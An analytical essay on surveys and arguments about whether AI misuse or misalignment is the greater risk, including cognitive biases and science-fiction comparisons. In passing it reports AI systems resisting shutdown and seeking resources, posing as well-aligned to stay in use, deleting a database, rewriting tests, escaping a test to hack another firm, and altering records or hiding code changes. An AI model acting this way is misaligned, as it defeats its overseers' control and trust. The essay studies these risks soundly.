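Saeri and colleagues counted a risk under weapons and cyberattacks if the harm required a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if the harm could also occur in other ways. They acknowledge that the two categories overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly fits both. The misalignment category also overlaps with dangerous capabilities, because its definition includes systems that use dangerous capabilities to seek power.

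MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains that the percentages shouldn't be combined into a single figure, because the categories overlap and the chances aren't independent. The totals are therefore meaningless whether someone adds the 21.5% to weapons and cyberattacks (42.5% for misuse, 17% for misalignment) or to misalignment (21% for misuse, 38.5% for misalignment).

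Among the experts' top concerns, weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%) are both misuse. Between 27% and 49% of the experts chose at least one of them, depending on how many chose both. Between 22% and 40% chose dangerous capabilities or misalignment. Because these ranges overlap, the published shares also can't show which pair concerned more of the experts.

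### What the experts' percentages mean

The study's probability estimates are very high, partly because it defines catastrophe broadly. The definition covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a complete loss of privacy, so a wave of cyberattacks could count as a catastrophe without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that in a year.

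The study's top level of harm has no upper limit, so it covers both a $150 billion loss and human extinction. Misuse and misalignment could therefore have similar chances of reaching it but differ enormously in expected harm. If most of the catastrophes that experts imagined from cyberattacks were financial, and more of those from misalignment were deadly, misalignment would be worse even with a lower chance of reaching the top level. The opposite could be true if they were thinking mainly of engineered viruses for misuse and costly software failures for misalignment. The study didn't collect estimates of how far above the threshold each disaster would be.

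The experts may also have overestimated the risks. On average, they gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with countermeasures. That includes toxic content, such as hate speech, although one panelist wrote that a catastrophe from toxic content alone was unlikely. When a survey asks people to divide points among five boxes, many will put a few points in each, which can make unlikely outcomes look more likely than respondents think they are.

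Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Those tournaments asked about much bigger disasters, such as one that kills 800 million people, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the experts'. Still, the experts' ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than their percentages.

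An average can also hide sharp disagreement. If 80 people out of 100 put a risk at 5% and the other 20 put it at 65%, the average is 17%, which nobody gave. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about misalignment than about risks such as cybercrime, which have past cases to learn from. Field surveyed AI experts to study where such disagreements come from (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025).

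Some of the disagreement was about what counts as misalignment. One panelist doubted that AI systems were advanced enough to "create their own goals yet". Another counted a case in which a coding agent deleted part of a company's database while working through its own list of steps, and argued that the same thing could happen to aviation records. A third expected many limited agents to cause many small and medium harms, rather than one superintelligent system. These experts were giving probabilities for rather different things under one label. The weapons and cyberattacks category was also very broad, ranging from national weapons programmes to a single person with a commercial chatbot.

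### What earlier surveys add

In 2021, researchers surveyed people who work on AI risk about how AI might lead to an existential catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes two of the scenarios. In the first, one or a few superintelligent AI systems unexpectedly gain far more advanced technology than anyone else and use it to pursue untested goals. In the second, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, training favours systems that appear to have good goals. Some of these systems actually seek power, and behave well because that is the best way to stay in use and gain control of resources.

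The other main scenarios were AI systems pursuing targets that are easy to measure but not what people want, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. Respondents rated the five scenarios about equally likely, but three involve AI systems with the wrong goals and only one is plainly misuse. If all five are equally likely and don't overlap, misalignment is three times as likely as misuse to be the cause, or one and a half times as likely if war counts as misuse. Counting scenarios separately affects the comparison here, as splitting up categories did in the 2024 survey, but in the opposite direction.

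These respondents had chosen to work on AI risk, many of them because they already feared misalignment. The question also covered only existential catastrophes, so it left out ordinary fraud and hacking, where misuse is most common. Misuse could cause most of the harm in a typical year even if misalignment accounts for most of the risk of extinction.

In 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues ran a much larger survey, of 2,778 researchers. According to IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024), all of them had published peer-reviewed work in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. The median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

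Grace's team also asked researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved, and 86% said that AI making it easy to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73% for both AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. None of the five scenarios that worried the most researchers was specifically about an AI system with the wrong goals. So researchers could rank misuse high among their concerns and still see a one-in-twenty chance of AI causing a permanent disaster.

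O'Donovan and colleagues criticise this survey for treating researchers as if they could predict the future, and point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it. The first criticism is fair, because publishing a paper on machine translation doesn't make someone good at estimating the chance of extinction. Comparing the two surveys' figures directly would be a mistake, though, because they measure different things. The 5% from 2023 is how likely a typical researcher thought an outcome was, and the 3.4% from 2024 is the share of researchers who named it as their greatest worry. If every researcher's estimate doubled, the first figure would rise to 10%, while the second could stay the same.

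Grace and her colleagues published their results in a journal in 2025, which makes their survey look more recent than it is. The researchers they surveyed answered before the 2024 survey and well before the Delphi study.

### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies set out to compare misuse with misalignment. A survey that did so would first need questions that separate them by cause. For example, it could ask experts to imagine that AI plays a central part in an event that kills at least a million people before 2035, and then to divide 100 points among these explanations:

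- someone used AI to cause the deaths on purpose;
- nobody wanted the deaths, and an AI system did what a mistaken or careless person had set it to do;
- an AI system was pursuing something that its developers and users did not intend;
- two or more of these were necessary.

The last option matters because a criminal might release an agent that then goes further than the criminal wanted. Without it, experts would have to assign such cases arbitrarily to misuse or misalignment, and the result would depend on how they did it. The survey would also need to ask how likely the event is. Otherwise an expert who sees almost no danger from either cause would look the same as one who expects disaster.

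A survey that repeated the question for events of different sizes would show whether the ranking changes with scale. For example, an expert might give misuse 80 points for a $1 billion loss but 20 points for human extinction. The survey should also vary the time limit, because a five-year limit leaves out dangers that experts expect later.

To compare causes, the same experts would need to rate all of them, because some people give high numbers to everything. Suppose three experts put the chance of a misuse disaster at 40%, 10% and 2%, and the chance of a misalignment disaster at 30%, 5% and 1%. They disagree about how dangerous AI is, but all three think misuse is the more likely cause of disaster. If one group had rated misuse and another had rated misalignment, differences in the groups' general attitudes to risk could have hidden this agreement or made experts appear to agree when they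 didn't.

It would also help to put the same questions to people who build AI systems, people who study security and crime, people who study AI risk, and forecasters with a good record. AI developers may know more than police fraud investigators about how agents behave, but less about how criminals behave. Paying participants and following up with those who don't reply would make the results more representative than those of a survey that 92% of people ignore. The survey would have to take place now, because every expert survey described here ended before the agent incidents of 2026.

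## The reasons people give for worrying more about misuse

Surveys usually record which danger worries people most, but not why. Two researchers might both choose misuse, one because she thinks AI systems can't have goals of their own, the other because he thinks they won't be powerful enough to matter for 40 years. If an AI agent pursued a goal that nobody had given it, she would have reason to change her mind, but he might not. Interviewers can distinguish these two views by asking people for their reasons.

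Interviews are a poor guide to how common a view is, though, because they involve few people and each conversation takes its own course.

### Interviews with researchers and sceptics

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Gates picked 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading AI conferences and found the other five through recommendations. The invitation didn't mention risks from advanced AI, so it shouldn't have attracted mainly people already worried about them.

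Gates asked researchers about the argument that highly intelligent systems will be dangerous because they won't do exactly what their designers intended. Of the 95 who responded, 55 accepted it at some point in the conversation. Those who objected often expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or to catch it in testing. Seventeen of the 97 researchers interviewed said misuse concerned them more than misalignment. The true number may be higher, because Gates didn't ask everyone to compare the two. The counts are approximate, since one person sorted most of the answers into themes and nobody thoroughly checked the sorting.

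*Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (Trötzmüller, 2022) reports interviews with 22 members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider AI a leading threat to humanity, but the invitations, posted in the movement's online groups, asked for people who thought concerns about advanced AI were overblown. About half of the participants didn't work with AI at all. The interviews contain many arguments, but they can't show how sceptics rank misuse against misalignment, because the main question excluded cases where someone deliberately uses AI as a weapon.

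*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews that the research organisation FAR AI held with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. FAR AI chose them partly for their seniority and variety of opinion. When asked how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, seven gave some support to a scenario in which a misaligned system takes over, and two rejected it. The other eight didn't necessarily disagree, since not every interview covered every topic. One expert worried more about people misusing AI models that anyone can download. Another, Richard Ngo, expected the line between misalignment and misuse to blur.

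The most recent of these accounts is from the journalist Jasmine Sun, who has had long off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading AI companies. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80,000 Hours, 2026), recorded in June, she reports that nearly all of them expected AI to destroy many jobs soon. She doesn't say how many ranked misuse above misalignment, but she met a few influential people in the field who didn't mind whether humans stay in charge, or who preferred that AI take over. Someone with this view could rank misuse first even if they thought humans would probably lose control, because they wouldn't consider that a harm.

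### Interviews with the public

There is much less evidence of this kind about the general public. According to *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), researchers still know little about how ordinary people perceive the risks of AI systems that generate text and images. No published interviews or focus groups from 2025 or 2026 appear to cover why people rank misuse above misalignment, or the reverse.

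The closest evidence is from the polling company YouGov, which used an AI to interview 1,263 British adults in April 2026. The AI first asked each person what they would like to tell the leaders of the biggest AI companies. Misuse and online harms came up in 32% of the interviews, and safety and catastrophic risk in 26%. The participants had agreed to chat with an AI, so they don't represent the country. The safety category also includes weapons and military use, so some people counted in it were probably worried about what people would do with AI. One man feared both that someone could imitate a child's voice to alarm a parent and that people could lose control of the technology. In the American version, 20% of 1,184 people raised long-term existential risk, but YouGov published no percentage for misuse.

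Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an even larger project, also used an AI interviewer, but all its participants were users of Claude, the company's own product. People who dislike or fear AI are less likely to be among them.

In a written survey, the Pew Research Center asked Americans to describe the main risks of AI in their own words. The leading answers concerned the loss of human abilities, such as creativity, and the loss of control, according to Robert Wiblin's September 2025 interview with Eileen Yam, who directs the centre's research on science and society. Neither answer clearly describes misuse in the strict sense.

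Recent focus groups have mostly discussed other questions. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) combined five focus groups with a survey about regulation. The groups in Minderoo's *Data Privacy Data Centres and Copyright*, held in Australia in May and June 2026, covered data centres, copyright, workplace surveillance and general attitudes. People may also hide their worries in focus groups because they have to speak in front of strangers. In the British research for *2024 Assessment of Public Anxieties About AI* (2025), 86% of focus-group participants said they had no significant concerns about AI, but anonymous surveys and private interviews then revealed deep anxieties about jobs, privacy and ethics.

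The reasons examined below therefore come mainly from researchers and from people who follow the debate. Ordinary people may have others.

| Reason for putting misuse first | What it is mainly about |
|---|---|
| AI is a tool, and tools have no aims | Likelihood |
| Someone can always switch it off | Likelihood, and how far the damage spreads |
| Misuse is happening now | Timing |
| Bad people are certain, bad machines are conjecture | How much is known |
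| Talk of rogue AI serves the companies | The motives of those who warn |

Some people also dismiss rogue AI as science fiction, which raises separate questions.

### Tools and aims

Several of Trötzmüller's interviewees described AI as a tool that people will always supervise. One found it hard to imagine a business asking an AI system to solve a problem and then not judging the solution. Another couldn't see why anyone would let the same system both devise a plan and carry it out.

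This prediction about how people would use AI has turned out to be wrong. Businesses now pay for AI agents because the agents plan and carry out tasks without someone approving every step. A person may look at the finished work, but by then the agent has already sent the emails or changed the files.

A system could act unsupervised and still do only what someone told it to, so acting unsupervised doesn't show that a tool has aims of its own. But the game-playing agent that ran past the coin presumably had no conscious wishes, and it still pursued a goal that its designers hadn't chosen.

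Alex Turner, one of the experts McLean interviewed, gave a better argument for trusting AI systems. He pointed out that someone can type a few words into one of today's language models and usually get what they had in mind. The genie in older stories about AI, by contrast, follows the literal words of a request and ruins everything else. Turner thought an AI takeover was possible, but expected that a human would have asked for it.

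This is good evidence that misunderstanding is a smaller danger than people once feared, but weaker evidence against misalignment in general, because a system can interpret a request correctly and still do something else. For example, a system that rewrites a programmer's tests may have correctly interpreted the request as one for working code.

In a survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI, Field found that experts also disagree about whether AI is a tool or could have aims of its own. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Field had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference, and about 10% responded. The sample included few safety researchers, and most of them came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge that Field also attended.

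Field describes two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to think that advanced systems will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, and that AI researchers should worry about catastrophe. In the tool view, harm from AI can only come from people, through malice or mistakes, so misuse ranks above misalignment almost by definition.

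However, the two views are better understood as ends of a range, because most experts don't hold either one completely. The average answer to whether future AI systems will be tools without goals was 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, almost exactly in the middle. Some correlations in Field's chart of the clusters are as low as 0.25, which means one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in another.

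The same idea appears in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article about the 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. It says few researchers named existential risk because they tend to see AI as normal technology and worry about who is using it. This is plausible, but a researcher who mentioned criminals may still think AI could have goals.

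### Switching it off

In Field's survey, 35% of respondents agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. Some of Trötzmüller's interviewees said the same, and one thought ordinary computer security was already good enough to guarantee it.

The main counterargument is instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these are useful for almost any final goal. Suppose one AI agent's goal is to raise a shop's sales and another's is to translate every Portuguese novel. Neither can succeed if someone switches it off, and both could do more with extra money and computing power. So each has a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, even though nobody told it to do either.

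One of Trötzmüller's interviewees objected that a system would learn to avoid shutdown only if its training had penalised shutdown. That is reasonable for a system that only repeats what earned high scores, but one that can plan doesn't need to have been penalised, just as a person doesn't need to have fallen off a cliff to avoid one. Given the information that it runs on a computer and that computers can lose power, it can work out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task.

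Instrumental convergence gives a system a reason to resist being switched off, but that reason may not be decisive. The system would resist only if it could plan, could predict that someone might switch it off, and put its task ahead of obeying. A chatbot that answers a question in two seconds gains nothing by staying on afterwards. The argument matters most for agents that work on long tasks and have access to other computers.

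An off switch can also fail when the system doesn't resist. Somebody has to notice the problem in time, find every computer running the system and accept the consequences of shutting it down. A hospital that relies on an AI system to schedule its operations may hesitate to turn it off when it only suspects a problem. Shutting a system down is harder when there are many copies. Adam Gleave told McLean that an AI system no more capable than he is could be a serious threat if it could cheaply run many copies of itself.

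One reason to worry about misuse is that a misused model can be harder to shut down. A company normally wants to stop its own agent when it goes wrong, but a criminal who has downloaded an AI model wants to keep it running, and nobody else may be able to turn it off.

### What unfamiliarity shows

Field asked AI experts how well they knew several terms from AI safety research. According to the abstract, only 21% had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it. The other 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, so most of the experts didn't know a central argument for the danger they were judging.

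People who knew the safety terms were more worried on average. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans) thought that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was less strongly linked to people's views. Of those who knew the term, 29% thought future AI would be a tool without goals, versus 41% of the others. Only about 23 people in the sample knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, so this 12-point gap could easily be chance.

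Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the link could run the other way, because people read more about dangers they already find plausible. Similarly, most people who can define an astrological "trine" believe in astrology, but astronomers who have never heard the word aren't wrong to reject it. An expert may also know an argument without knowing its name. About half of the participants expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation, but only 37% knew even a little about "instrumental convergence", the term for the argument that it would. So at least 14% of the sample expected such drives while hardly knowing the term.

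Field found that the most concerned experts knew slightly less than the other participants about the technical side of machine learning, so if unfamiliarity discredited a view, it would count against theirs too.

A better test is to give people the arguments and see whether they change their minds. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages, including a warning about misalignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. This counts somewhat against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the case, though participants read for only a few minutes and the sample was too small to detect modest effects. Similarly, in Gates's interviews, researchers who had heard of AI alignment were only a little more likely than the others to accept the argument for it.

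Unfamiliarity does make an expert's opinion less useful as evidence. If an expert has never heard an argument, their confidence that AI is safe reveals little about whether the argument is right. Their opinion would be more informative if they had examined the argument and rejected it.

### Present harm and certain villains

Some people rank misuse first because it is already causing harm. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees wanted to know which AI systems had already gone wrong and how, and complained of hearing big arguments with few specifics. That was a fair request in 2022, but this reason is worth rechecking now because OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked into another company in 2026.

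Misuse is already hurting people, which is a good reason to spend money on fighting it now. But present harm is a less reliable guide to which danger will be greater later. In January 2020, influenza was killing far more people than the new coronavirus. Comparing today's harms therefore can't rule out that misalignment will overtake misuse, although most new threats don't grow as the coronavirus did.

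The same person can rank the two dangers differently for the present and the future. For a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *Alignment and safety challenges in a superintelligent AI landscape*, Jõemaa interviewed five members of online communities that discuss AI alignment. They saw fake videos and similar abuses as a problem today, but unintended consequences as the bigger risk in the future. However, five people from such communities can't represent anyone else.

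A related reason is that people know malicious humans exist but see malicious machines as speculative. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees compared warnings about AI to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money by threatening an enormous but wildly improbable harm. Someone who judges threats by multiplying the probability of harm by its size may pay the stranger without any evidence if the threatened harm is large enough.

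A misuse disaster requires more than the existence of criminals. AI must also make some of them able to cause it, and everyone else must fail to stop them. Suppose it is certain that someone wants to cause a disaster, there is a 5% chance that AI makes such a person capable of it, and there is a 20% chance that nobody then stops them. The chance of disaster is then 1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1%. For misalignment, suppose there is a 20% chance that a powerful system acquires a dangerous goal, a 30% chance that it is then able to cause a disaster, and a 20% chance that nobody stops it. The chance of disaster is then 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.2%. These figures are invented, but they show that a danger whose first step is certain can be less likely overall than one whose first step is doubtful.

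The argument is stronger for smaller harms. Many criminals defrauded pensioners before AI existed, so they don't need new powers from AI to do it. For ordinary crime, the later steps of the argument are therefore nearly as certain as the first.

### Who gains from the warnings

Jasmine Sun says that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it is just marketing. The suspicion is that AI companies talk about dangerous machines to make their products sound powerful. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees was similarly suspicious of people in AI who asked a charitable movement to put large sums into AI research, since that research gave them their jobs.

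This suspicion has some support. 80,000 Hours summarises Sun's view that for five years the leading companies stressed the risks of AI partly to attract talented staff and investors. But a motive for giving a warning doesn't make the warning false. If a roofer who would profit from the repair tells a homeowner that her roof is about to leak, she should get a second opinion rather than assume the roof is sound.

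Companies also have a motive to emphasize misuse over misalignment, because misuse puts much of the blame on customers and criminals, while misalignment is a fault in the product. Insiders may play down their fears too. Sun reports that "doomer", a label for people who expect AI to end in disaster, carries the lowest status in Silicon Valley. People who hope to be hired there therefore have a reason to keep quiet.

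Sun's remedy is to ask people with different interests, including academics, policymakers and both political parties. When they agree, she thinks the danger is probably real. Like any argument about motives, this only helps readers decide how much weight to give a warning, so claims about how an AI system behaves still have to be tested on the system.

### How people judge danger

Psychologists have found several habits of thought that could influence how people rank misuse and misalignment, whatever reasons they give. Most of these findings come from research on other dangers.

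People tend to judge things as more common when examples come to mind easily. In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman played people recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who judged whether a list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners, asked to recall the names, remembered more of the famous ones.

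People may rank misuse higher because examples of it are easier to recall. Many have heard of someone who lost money to a scam, but few have encountered an AI agent that disobeyed its instructions. Ease of recall also seems to affect how people judge causes of death. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues, Americans judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, although stroke killed roughly 11 times as many people. Murders appear in the news far more often than strokes do.

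People may worry more about AI misuse because examples of it come to mind more easily, but this is mostly an inference. The closest test is a 2025 study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, in which about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States were shown news headlines about AI. Headlines about existential risk made readers more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as misinformation, which still worried them more. So vivid news can raise a fear about AI without necessarily changing which fear is greatest. The experiment didn't measure how easily examples came to mind, and it didn't compare misuse with misalignment.

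Dread and novelty may instead make people worry more about misalignment. Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new and controllable they were. Two groups of qualities, which Slovic called "dread" and "unknown", explained most of the differences. "Dread" covers hazards that feel uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and "unknown" covers hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted the government to regulate it. In an early study, students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while risk experts ranked it 20th.

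A machine that escapes human control would presumably score much higher than a fraudulent phone call on Slovic's scales of dread and the unknown. Yet most people in the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll put human users ahead of autonomous AI. Other influences may have been stronger, or respondents may have imagined misuse as something equally dreadful, such as an engineered plague. No study appears to have compared misuse and misalignment on these scales.

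People also judge a harm to be greater when someone intended it. Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske tested this in 2013 with a story about a company boss whose bad investment cost his employees part of their pay. Some participants read that he lost the money on purpose to make the staff work harder, while others read that he had expected a profit. The employees lost the same amount in both versions, but participants thought the harm was greater when it was intentional. In related experiments, people overestimated the financial cost of intended damage even when they could earn money for accuracy. Ames and Fiske warned that people may concentrate on deliberate harms and neglect accidental ones that do as much damage.

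This suggests that people may overrate malicious use of AI compared with human error. Misalignment is a harder case, because people don't judge machines quite as they judge each other. For *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues gave Americans dozens of stories in which something went wrong, telling some participants that a person was responsible and others that a machine was. Participants tended to judge people by their intentions and machines by the results, so they were often harsher on a machine that caused an accident than on a person who did the same. But they were judging wrongdoing after the event, and someone who condemns a machine for an accident may still think such accidents are rare.

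## Whether resemblance to science fiction counts against a risk

In the 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, one researcher feared people more than rogue machines, and set the latter aside as a "HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario". HAL 9000 is the ship's computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and Skynet is the military computer that starts a nuclear war in *The Terminator* (1984). Another respondent complained that people see AI as evil in itself, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie", and said they should know roughly how it works, as they do with a car or a washing machine.

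Butterick's *Domination* quotes a US congressman who similarly argued for light regulation on the grounds that AI's possible harms don't include "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world".

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected to sorting AI disasters into accidents and misuse. In a comment under the post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defended the distinction because listeners so often miss it. Byrnes finds that when someone talks about AI killing everyone, ordinary people sometimes assume that somebody must have wanted that to happen. They think a deliberate catastrophe could really happen but regard one that nobody wanted as "weird sci-fi stuff", and they keep assuming intent however often Byrnes corrects them. This is one person's impression, but if the reaction is common, some people who rank misuse first have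 never really considered misalignment.

### What the dismissal assumes

As a formal argument, the dismissal looks like this:

1. Films and novels often show AI turning on people.
2. Things that happen in science fiction don't happen in real life.
3. Therefore AI won't turn on people.

The first premise is true, but the second has clear exceptions. John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider* featured a program that spread itself through a computer network, and real programs of this kind, called worms, have since done enormous damage. Most inventions in science fiction never arrive, so a more careful premise would say that they *usually* don't happen. But that is a reason to doubt a claim only if its only support is a story.

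The people who made *2001* and *The Terminator* needed a villain and had no AI agents to study, so they would probably have made the same films whether or not AI was going to be dangerous.

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For films about AI takeover, the ratio is about 1, so they should leave a person's estimate of the risk where it was. Someone who put the chance of a takeover at 5% before hearing of *The Terminator* should still put it at 5% afterwards. Even someone who credits screenwriters with a little foresight, and uses a ratio of 1.1, should move only to about 5.5%. For the films to lower the estimate, writers would have to be less likely to invent hostile machines if such machines were really coming, and it is hard to see why they would be.

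The same reasoning counts against people who use films to support their fears. A risk's resemblance to the plot of *The Matrix* is no better as a reason to worry about it than as a reason to dismiss it.

Resemblance to a film can count against a risk when the risk depends on the film's specific details. A forecaster can say that an AI system might do harm by any of several methods, but a screenwriter has to choose one and show it. If a plot depends on six independent details, each with an even chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. We can therefore be almost certain that the events of *The Terminator* won't happen, but that is very little evidence about whether AI will harm people in some other way. The congressman's robot army is easy to dismiss for the same reason. Butterick calls it economically irrational, since an AI system fighting people would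 have simpler and cheaper methods than building mechanical soldiers, but dismissing the army doesn't rule out those methods.

Misuse is common in fiction too. James Bond's enemies threaten cities with stolen weapons, and in the film *12 Monkeys* (1995) a man deliberately releases a virus that kills most of humanity. Few people conclude from such stories that engineered plagues are fantasy. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the state watches its citizens through screens in their homes, and people who oppose surveillance quote the book as a warning.

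Someone might defend the double standard by pointing out that people have attempted mass murder with unusual weapons. Members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, and no machine has done anything comparable of its own accord. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on precedent and would be just as good if nobody had ever made a film about either danger.

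### Whether films inflate belief

A more careful sceptic would say that films explain why people believe in rogue AI, without claiming that this disproves the risk. In *The case for Terminator analogies*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2022) quotes a BBC article that makes this argument by comparing *The Terminator* to *Jaws*, which made people more afraid of sharks than the facts justified. In the same article, Edward Grefenstette, then a researcher at Facebook, said of uncontrollable, all-powerful AI, "that's not going to happen".

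This argument has some support from research on ease of recall, and it is a good reason to distrust a fear that comes from films. But people can check how dangerous sharks are by looking up how many swimmers they have bitten, and that number doesn't depend on who has seen *Jaws*. Similarly, films had no bearing on whether the game-playing agent ran past its coin.

Only about 9% of British adults would have named AI as a likely cause of extinction in 2024, though stories about rogue AI have been popular for decades. If films had greatly inflated belief in rogue AI, one might expect more people to name it. The films may still have raised the figure from a lower level.

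Critics have used the same argument against people who warn of disaster. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for relying on vague theory illustrated with parables and for devoting one of its three parts to a story about a fictional AI called Sable. Such a story can help readers see how one event might lead to another, but it can't show that the events are likely, because the authors chose them.

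### The dispute over *The Terminator*

Many people who warn about misalignment avoid comparing it to *The Terminator*. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that the real risk didn't look much like the film, and that stories about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the subject by making it seem ridiculous. In a 2018 conversation with Yudkowsky, the podcaster Sam Harris called spontaneously malicious machines a "cartoon fear". Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

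The pseudonymous blogger skluug collected these remarks in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (2022) and replied that they get *Terminator* wrong, because Skynet doesn't hate anybody. In the first film, it attacks because it has classed all people as a threat, including those on its own side. In the second, its operators panic at how fast it is learning and try to shut it down, so it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home. HAL, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, attacks the crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would endanger the mission.

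These are all cases of instrumental convergence rather than hatred. As skluug admits, other stories fit the complaint better. A machine in *The Matrix* calls humanity a plague, and the computer in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* hates people intensely.

Yglesias, writing in his newsletter Slow Boring, says the films get two more things right. Skynet's builders instructed it to eliminate threats, and it applied the instruction to everyone, including the people it was supposed to defend. A real system can go wrong in roughly this way, by following its instructions in a way that nobody foresaw. The films also show why the problem is hard to stop. In the second film, the heroes destroy the research behind Skynet, but the third reveals that they only delayed the disaster. Yglesias's explanation is that competing armies won't give up a useful weapon after the loss of one laboratory.

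The time travel is nonsense, as both writers accept, and the gunfights with androids have little to do with the real concern. A less obvious distortion is that the films make people and machines fairly evenly matched. The machines never do anything especially clever, probably because there would be no film if humans had no chance. For skluug, this means the real danger could be worse than the one on screen.

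The agent in the coin game learned the wrong goal without becoming conscious, and its training scores were excellent throughout. The films also make the danger begin when the machine becomes conscious. Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 one morning and the war follows, so a viewer could easily conclude that AI is safe until then.

Finally, real failures can look like poor office work, so someone watching for the obvious hostility of machines in films would miss them. In simulated workplaces, Anthropic has studied agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled transcripts.

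skluug is right about Skynet's motives, and Piper is probably right about what many listeners imagine when they hear its name. Neither essay tests whether the comparison helps to persuade people, but skluug argues that denying the resemblance can backfire. If a speaker says the risk is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines killing everyone, the audience will wonder whether they misunderstood or the speaker is hiding something.

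As a precedent, skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who says the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* coincided with political support for work on asteroid threats. But Ord also mentions that a comet had recently hit Jupiter and made the news, so it is hard to know how much the films contributed. Yglesias argues that if complacent researchers dislike the *Terminator* comparison, worried ones should embrace it. This argument is weak, because researchers might also dislike the comparison for being misleading.

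### What studies of fiction and opinion have found

The best-known experiment concerns "killer robots", campaigners' name for weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding. Supporters of these weapons have accused the campaigners of exploiting fears that come from films. To test this, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which science fiction films and series they had seen and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half answered the film questions first, so that they would have killer robots in mind when they gave their opinions. Young and Carpenter described the results on the politics website Good Authority.

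On average, this reminder made no significant difference, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots". People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and answering the film questions first strengthened their opposition. When participants explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. In a separate article, Carpenter concluded that people fear these weapons because the weapons are frightening, regardless of what they are called.

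The experiment is good evidence that a brief reminder of films doesn't change most people's opinions. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of watching films, because Young and Carpenter could randomise the order of the questions but not what people had seen. Fans may have opposed the weapons for another reason, such as having thought about them more. Opposing autonomous weapons is also different from expecting AI to pursue its own goals, since people can oppose them because a general could misuse a weapon that works perfectly.

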